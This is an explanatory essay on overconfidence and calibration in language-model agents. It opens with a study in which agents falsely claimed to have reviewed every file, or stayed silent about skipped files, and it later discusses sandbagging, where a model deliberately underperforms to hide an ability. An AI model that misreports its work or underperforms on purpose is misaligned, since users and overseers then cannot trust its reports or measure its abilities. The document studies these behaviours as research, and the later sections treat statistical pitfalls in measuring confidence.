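At the end of a long task, an agent chooses what to report about its work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, which compares an agent's final report with the record of what it did. Twelve models reviewed sets of files in five scenarios, such as a security audit of a billing service and a check of a collection of mathematical proofs. The files were small enough in total for every model to read them all, and the prompts asked the agents to report how they had scoped their review. A file counted as opened if the agent or any of its subagents had seen at least one line found only in that file.

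Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete. In 27.5% it did not mention the gap, and in 19.6% it admitted it. The table shows the outcomes for five of the models, with 100 runs each.

| Model | Opened every file | Admitted a gap | Did not mention the gap | Falsely claimed a complete review |
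|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. False claims may be less common on other work, because the researchers made the scenarios demanding after simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior. But the problem also occurs outside the laboratory. The researchers cite an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which agents' inaccurate reports about their own work made up 23% of the misaligned behavior identified.

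An agent that falsely claims "I read every file" is not necessarily overconfident, because the claim is about the past and the record that contradicts it is already in the agent's context. If false claims came from honest misjudgment, they should be rarer when an agent has read very little, but agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. Models also report similar gaps differently. GPT-5.6-terra and Grok-4.6 each left files unopened in 82 runs, but GPT-5.6-terra claimed a complete review in 28 of them and Grok-4.6 in 8.

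Smyth and colleagues suggest that training rewards the appearance of completed work. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a report of a complete review, 0.6 for a report that admits gaps, and 0 for a false claim that it catches. Falsely claiming completion then has the higher expected score whenever the chance of not being caught is above 0.6, even for an agent that remembers exactly which files it skipped. Its claim would at most imply confidence that the grader won't catch it. OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and it reported reducing such claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The three GPT-5.6 models, released later, still claimed completion or did not mention the gap in 94% of their incomplete reviews.

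The habit could also arise even if the grader were hard to fool. If the model could finish every training task, a model that learned to report completion would have behaved the same as one that learned to complete the work. The two would differ only on longer or more tedious tasks. Smyth and colleagues did not test either explanation.

A mistaken belief is more plausible when an agent delegates, because it may have only a subagent's report that the files were read. In a further 1,200 runs, the researchers either required or prohibited delegation for six Claude and GPT models. When delegation was required, the agents more often opened every file, but a larger share of the Claude models' incomplete reviews were misleading. Anthropic has acknowledged that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without checking them.

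Yudkowsky (2026), in *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)*, offers a third explanation, based on his own use of recent models. He argues that the part of a model that talks to the user does not seem to control the part that writes code. He compares the talking part to the German ambassador in Moscow in 1941, who gave friendly assurances, and probably believed them, until hours before Germany invaded. On this view, a false report could be sincere and still be no evidence of the beliefs that guided the work. This is an untested analogy, and OverclaimBench does not settle whether it is right, because a model may not consult the record when writing its report, even if the record is in context.

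To test whether an agent that claimed a complete review mistakenly believed its claim, researchers could ask it afterwards which files it had not opened and reward it only for accuracy. If it lists the missing files correctly, it almost certainly did not believe its claim, unless the question prompted it to check the record for the first time. If it still insists that it read everything, a mistaken belief is more likely, though a habit of claiming completion could also produce that answer.

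### Underrating general ability and overrating the task in hand

A model can be overconfident about a particular task and still underestimate its abilities in general. In quick experiments for *LLMs don’t know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked recent models which model they were and how capable they were. Without a system prompt that identified them, they could identify their family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but not their version or tier within it. They also underestimated their score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Claude Fable 5.2 gave itself a similar score to Claude Haiku 5.5, which belongs to a smaller and cheaper line.

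The models barely changed their estimates when they could use the web and write code to test themselves. Most of the changes came from models working out when their training data ended and inferring that they must have been released after that date. Variengien suggests that models' views of themselves may come mainly from training data about older systems, and hardly at all from their own record of solving hard tasks.

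If that is right, the two kinds of estimate draw on different evidence. A model asked about its general ability may recall how older models performed. The same model asked about a patch it has just written looks at the patch, which usually seems reasonable because the model would have fixed any fault it noticed. Moore and Healy found that on hard tasks, people overestimate their own scores but underrate themselves compared with others. A score on a capability index is partly a comparison with other models, so a model could underestimate its score and still overestimate its work on difficult programming problems.

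Suppose a model solves 35% of tasks of a certain kind but believes it solves only 20%, based on what it has read about older models. It declines a task that gains 7 points for success and loses 3 for failure, though it should accept if its chance of success is above 30%. If its owner assigns it the task anyway, the model finishes a patch, finds nothing wrong with it and estimates a 73% chance of success. By the earlier rule, it then submits the patch when it should have handed the task over. An observer would infer underconfidence from the tasks the model declines and overconfidence from the work it submits. Raising all its estimates would correct the first error but worsen the second.

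## When a gap between confidence and success is not overconfidence

A system might report 80% confidence and succeed at 60% of its tasks because it overrates itself, but the same gap can appear if its reports are noisy, if the experimenter chose unusually hard tasks, or if the tests reject correct work. Psychologists have argued since the early 1990s about how much of human overconfidence comes from noise and from the choice of questions, and most of their arguments apply to AI systems too.

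### Random error

Researchers who grouped people's judgments by the true probability of an event generally found underconfidence, while those who grouped them by the stated probability generally found overconfidence. To try to resolve this contradiction, Erev, Wallsten and Budescu reanalyzed three studies in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (1994) and obtained both results from the same data.

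In this invented example, a system faces 300 tasks and knows its exact chance of success on each, but random error sometimes makes it report a different figure.

| | Reports 60% | Reports 80% | Reports 100% | Average report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks with a 60% chance | 70 | 20 | 10 | 68% |
| 100 tasks with an 80% chance | 20 | 60 | 20 | 80% |
| 100 tasks with a 100% chance | 10 | 20 | 70 | 92% |
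| Success rate | 68% | 80% | 92% | |

Over all 300 tasks, the system's average reported confidence and its success rate are both 80%. It still looks overconfident on the tasks where it reports 100%, because it succeeds on 92% of them, and underconfident on the tasks where success is certain, because its average report there is 92%.

Random error is therefore a good reason to distrust a finding about only the most confident answers. It is a weaker objection to an average gap over all tasks, because errors in opposite directions tend to cancel. They cancel less well near the ends of the scale, since a system with a 5% chance of success can overstate it by up to 95 points but understate it by only 5. Even so, estimates spread evenly at random between 0% and 100% would average only 50%, so this kind of error cannot explain why Gemini 3 Pro's estimates averaged 99% on coding tasks when it solved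 22% of them.

Noise in a system's choices can also make it look overconfident. Suppose the payoffs make only 10% of jobs worth accepting, and a calibrated system makes the wrong choice on a fifth of offers, whether or not they are worth accepting. It will accept 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 26%, of jobs. An observer who assumes that it always picks the option it rates best will conclude that it is overconfident. If 90% of jobs were worth accepting, the same system would accept 74% and look underconfident.

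### Hard tasks and easy tasks

Like people, language models tend to be overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern that psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested eleven models released in 2024 and 2025. The models' average confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam, where they got 59% right, but all except the smallest were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension. The nine-point average gap therefore depends on how many hard questions the researchers included.

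Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, argues that the effect reveals almost nothing about the person or system that shows it. Let d be the proportion of correct answers on a test and f the average confidence, so that overconfidence is f − d. Across a series of tests, overconfidence falls as scores rise whenever

sd(f) × corr(d, f) < sd(d),

where sd is the standard deviation and corr the correlation. A system that reports random numbers satisfies this condition, because the correlation is zero. A perfect judge usually satisfies it too. Suppose a system has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly, reports 70% every time, and takes many tests of 20 questions. Its scores will vary by luck, with a standard deviation of about 10 points. It will look overconfident by 10 points on a test where it scores 60% and underconfident by 10 on one where it scores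 80%.

Merkle's result for perfect judges assumes the tests differ in difficulty only because each contains a limited sample of questions. With 500 questions per test, luck would move the score by only about 2 points. On a test that really was harder, a perfect judge's confidence would fall along with its score. So the objection is strong against comparisons of short tests but weak against an effect that persists over hundreds of questions of clearly different difficulty.

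*Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) reviewed experiments in which people chose between two answers to general knowledge questions. The hard-easy effect almost vanished once the review allowed for luck in the scores and for errors near the ends of the confidence scale. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* explains that errors of the second kind arise because someone who has done extremely well has little room to overestimate their performance and plenty of room to underestimate it.

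### Ranking oneself above the median

Surveys often find that most people think they drive better than average. *Apparent Overconfidence* (Benoît and Dubra, 2011) showed that such findings alone cannot establish overconfidence, because perfectly rational people could give the same answers.

Suppose there are 30 new drivers, ten each of low, medium and high skill, and none knows which group they belong to. In their first year, low-skilled drivers have an 80% chance of an accident, medium-skilled drivers 40%, and high-skilled drivers none. On average, two low-skilled, six medium-skilled and ten high-skilled drivers will avoid an accident, or 18 in all. Since ten of these 18 are high-skilled, each driver without an accident should think they are probably in the top third. Sixty percent of drivers will therefore believe this without having made an error.

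The example comes from *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?* (Benoît, Dubra and Moore, 2013), which also derives a general limit. If a fraction x of people each think they have at least a probability q of being in the top fraction y, their beliefs can all be rational as long as qx is no greater than y.

The same arithmetic applies to a system that accepts jobs. A calibrated system that accepts a fraction x of jobs at a threshold of q should be able to complete at least qx of all the jobs offered. If it can complete half of them, it may accept 90% at a threshold of 0.50 and still be calibrated, because it needs to be able to complete only 45% (0.5 × 0.9). A high acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence of overconfidence. The success rate on the accepted jobs is a stricter test, since a calibrated system's rate should be at least q.

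Benoît and colleagues ran both kinds of test on 129 people who were about to take a quiz. In each bet, participants could win $10 by placing high enough on the quiz or by drawing a winning chip from a bag.

| Bet on own score | Alternative | Chose own score | Most that could be rational | Placed high enough, of those who chose own score | Least that would be rational |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 60% chance | 64% | 83% | 55% | 60% |
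| Top 30% | 50% chance | 52% | 60% | 33% | 50% |

Both times, the number of people who bet on themselves was within the limit for a rational group. But only a third of those who bet on reaching the top 30% got there, and a rational group would do this badly less than 1% of the time. The shortfall on the other bet could easily have been luck.

In a second experiment, 74 students gave their probability of finishing in the top half. Rational answers would average 50%, or almost 52% with the rounding that the experiment required, but the actual average was 67%. Students with a perfect score on a five-question practice quiz gave themselves a 71% chance on average, and 71% of them finished in the top half. Those who had scored three or four gave themselves almost the same chance, 68% or 69%, but only about 40% of them finished in the top half.

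If the participants cared only about winning the money, these results answer the objection that rational people could have behaved the same way. But some may have enjoyed betting on themselves. The incentive to be accurate was also weak in the second experiment, where someone who overstated their chance by 30 percentage points would lose less than 54 cents on average. Benoît and colleagues list four other sound tests, of which two found that people ranked themselves too highly and two did not.

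Most studies of language models avoid the original objection because they compare a system's confidence with its own success rate rather than its rank. But a rational system's confidence can still be wrong on average for tasks unlike those it has learned from.

### Selecting tasks by their outcome

Some psychologists believed that experimenters had created much of the overconfidence they found by choosing tricky questions. People were less overconfident on sets of questions that represented a subject fairly. Critics replied that those sets were just easier, but Juslin and colleagues found that difficulty did not explain the whole difference.

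An experimenter who selects tasks by whether the system solved them can make a perfectly calibrated system look overconfident. Suppose a system gives 50 of 100 tasks a 0.9 chance of success and the other 50 a 0.5 chance, and it solves 45 of the first group and 25 of the second.

| | Rated 0.9 | Rated 0.5 | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 successes | 45 | 25 | 0.76 |
| 30 failures | 5 | 25 | 0.57 |

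The system's average confidence is 0.70, which matches its success rate. Its confidence averages 0.76 on the tasks it solved and 0.57 on the tasks it failed. If the experimenter builds a new test with equal numbers of solved and failed tasks, the system's average confidence becomes the midpoint of those two figures, or about 0.66, while its success rate is 0.50. The system then seems overconfident by 16 points, although nothing about it has changed.

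The new mix also turns reasonable choices into bad ones. On the new test, tasks rated 0.9 succeed 79% of the time and those rated 0.5 only 30% of the time. A system that accepts a task rated 0.5, gaining $1 if it succeeds and losing $1 if it fails, expects to break even but will lose 40 cents on average.

Selection can also make a calibrated system look underconfident. Suppose a system correctly gives half its tasks a 0.5 chance of success and the other half a 0.1 chance, so its success rate is 30%. Resampling to equal numbers of successes and failures would raise its success rate to 50% but its average confidence only to 0.34. In general, this kind of resampling leaves a calibrated system's average confidence between its original success rate and 50%. It therefore can't explain an average confidence of 80% in a system that ordinarily succeeds 60% of the time.

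Barkan and colleagues selected their contracts similarly, taking half from problems that all the models had solved and half from problems that all had failed. This left out the 676 of 1,140 problems on which the models' results had differed. The limit just given does not strictly apply, because the selection depended on every model's results rather than on a single model's. For a model that normally solves fewer than half of the problems, selection by its own results would have made it look less confident relative to its success rate. The strongest evidence that the overconfidence was real is that every model also overestimated itself in the first experiment, which used all 1,140 problems.

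The models could also have noticed that the mix of contracts was unusual. The prompt included a warning that some were very challenging, and a system that learned from its earlier results could have lowered its estimates from 0.9 and 0.5 to 0.79 and 0.30 and become calibrated again. Selection therefore accounts for high estimates better on the first contract than on the ninth. It still partly accounts for them on the ninth, because a model had at most eight results to learn from and got no feedback on contracts it declined.

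Cleaning the data can accidentally introduce selection. Michael and colleagues kept only the questions to which every model gave a usable answer, which reduced the logic puzzles from 230 to 86. They also dropped 54 answers in which models hedged with words such as "maybe". If models hedge mostly when they are unsure, dropping those answers removes some of the best evidence that their confidence reflects the limits of their ability.

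### Success under which conditions?

A system's success rate depends on the conditions it works under. Suppose a system has a 40% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt. Its chance of solving it within five attempts is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. If it reports 90% because it expects to test and revise its work, but the experimenter grades its first attempt, it will look overconfident by 50 points even though its estimate was accurate for the conditions it expected.

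Barkan and colleagues specified a single attempt in both of their first two experiments, but they told the model only in the second experiment's contract prompt that it would have to answer without a chain of thought, meaning without first reasoning in writing. In the first experiment, a model that normally reasons at length could therefore have predicted its usual performance, which might be better. This cannot explain the overconfidence of the models that could not reason at length, or the high estimates that continued after the contract prompt stated the restriction.

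Grading matters as much as the conditions of the attempt. Barkan and colleagues took their longer tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 problems. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 of those problems that models often failed. At least 82 of them (59.4%), or 16% of the whole benchmark, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. Epoch AI rates the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

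If an agent solved all 82 problems correctly and the tests rejected every solution, its measured success rate would be 16 points too low. An agent that seemed overconfident by 10 points might then be underconfident, while one that seemed overconfident by 30 points would still be overconfident by about 14. After submitting its work, an agent was told that tests would follow but was asked how likely it was that its edits had "resolved the issue", and it could be right about that and still fail the tests. In the contract experiment, however, the prompt defined a correct submission as one that passed every test, so an agent that ignored the risk of a faulty test was overestimating its chance of being paid.

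The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. This can raise a system's measured success rate above what it would achieve on new work, which can hide overconfidence that would show up after release.

A system may also deliberately underperform on a test. AI safety researchers call this "sandbagging" and worry that a system might do it to conceal a dangerous ability. If the system reports its ability honestly but holds back on the tasks, the gap will look like overconfidence. If it hides its ability in both, it may look perfectly calibrated. For example, if it reports a 0% chance of success and then fails every task, its forecasts are all correct. Calibration is therefore informative only if the system is trying to succeed.

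Actual overconfidence can make sandbagging easier to detect. Suppose a system aims for a score of 50%. It believes it would score 80% if it tried on every task, but it would score only 60%. It tries on 62.5% of the tasks, chosen at random, and deliberately fails the rest. Its score will be 0.625 × 0.60, or 37.5%, well below its target. Barkan and colleagues suggest that current models would undershoot by enough for evaluators to notice.

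### Faults of calibration scores

Even with a fair set of tasks and sound grading, the usual scores can mislead. Expected calibration error, for example, groups predictions into bins, and errors within a bin can cancel. Suppose a system reports 82% confidence on 50 tasks and succeeds at 92% of them, then reports 88% on another 50 and succeeds at 78%. If both groups fall in a bin that runs from 80% to 90%, the average confidence and the success rate are both 85%, so the error is zero. If the researcher splits the bin at 85%, the error becomes 10 points. The wider bin also hides the fact that the system was more confident on the group where it succeeded less often.

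Small bins have the opposite problem, because they count chance variation as calibration error. If a system correctly gives each of ten tasks a 50% chance of success, its success rate will differ from 50% by 12 points on average. Expected calibration error ignores the direction of each gap, so these chance differences don't cancel across bins, and a small study will tend to find poor calibration even when the system is well calibrated.

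The average of confidence minus success shows the direction of the gap, but opposite biases can cancel out. GPT-5-mini's self-estimates, for example, were far too low on some groups of cases and far too high on others. Researchers need both measures, and preferably separate results for each kind of task.

The wording of the question can even reverse the sign of the average gap. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) compares twelve models' accuracy with estimates of success based on questions about effort, ability and confidence. These are the average gaps for three of the models on the easier set of tasks, in percentage points.

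| Model | Effort | Ability | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | +1.5 | +0.4 | +10.8 |
| Claude | −16.9 | −8.4 | −2.5 |
| Llama | −11.6 | +15.3 | +25.2 |

Llama seems underconfident when the researcher asks about effort and badly overconfident when the researcher asks about confidence. Some of this disagreement may come from converting effort into a chance of success. But questions about ability and confidence also give different results, by 10 points for both GPT and Llama. On the harder tasks, the confidence question made all twelve models look more overconfident than before, and Claude's gap went from −2.5 to +19.6.

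### Comparing confidence with known probabilities

Michael and colleagues designed a test called LifeEval that avoids several of these problems. Each question gives a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the age at which the person will die and gives the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculate the actual probability from US government life tables by adding up the chances of death at each age in the range.

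Luck therefore doesn't affect the model's score. The researchers can also narrow the range to make the question harder without changing its subject. A model has all the information it needs to tell that guessing within one year is much harder than guessing within 20, so unexpected difficulty can't explain a gap between its confidence and its success.

The models still adjusted their confidence too little. Their average confidence rose from 34% when the guess had to be within one year to 81% when it had to be within 20 years, while the actual probability of success rose from 10% to 92%. Most models' guesses were nearly as good as possible, so poor guesses were not the main problem. Making the best possible guess on every question would have succeeded 56.8% of the time on average, and ten of the eleven models scored between 53% and 55%.

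Random reports alone do not fit these figures well. If some reports were accurate and the rest were random numbers averaging 50%, 61% of the reports would have to be random for the one-year questions but only 27% for the 20-year questions. A pull towards a higher default, around 66%, would fit both. That pull would be systematic, not random, and would make a model overconfident whenever the true chance was below the default.

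The last column of the next table shows how fast overconfidence rises with difficulty. This rate is 0 if confidence follows the actual probability exactly and about 1 if confidence does not respond to difficulty at all.

| Model | Average confidence | Average actual probability | Expected calibration error | Rise in overconfidence with difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 79.8% | 53.0% | 0.267 | 0.996 |
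| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 54.5% | 0.085 | 0.604 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.8% | 54.0% | 0.063 | 0.327 |
| o3 | 54.1% | 54.2% | 0.029 | 0.189 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.2% | 54.4% | 0.031 | 0.053 |

o3's average confidence nearly matches its average success, but its rate of 0.189 implies that its confidence is about 9 points too high when the best possible guess has a 10% chance of being right, and about 7 points too low when that chance is 92%. DeepSeek-R1 has a larger average gap but adjusts better to difficulty. The five models marketed as reasoning models had an average rate of 0.17, compared with 0.73 for the other six, so the test does not inevitably produce the hard-easy effect.

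LifeEval covers only one subject, and the models may have seen the life tables in training. The tables use death rates from a single period, so a model's estimates could reasonably differ from them if they allow for people living longer in future. The test also measures only stated confidence, but a researcher could extend it to choices by having a model choose between betting on its own guess and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. The researcher could then compare the confidence implied by these choices with the actual probability that each guess is right, without estimating a success rate from a sample of tasks.
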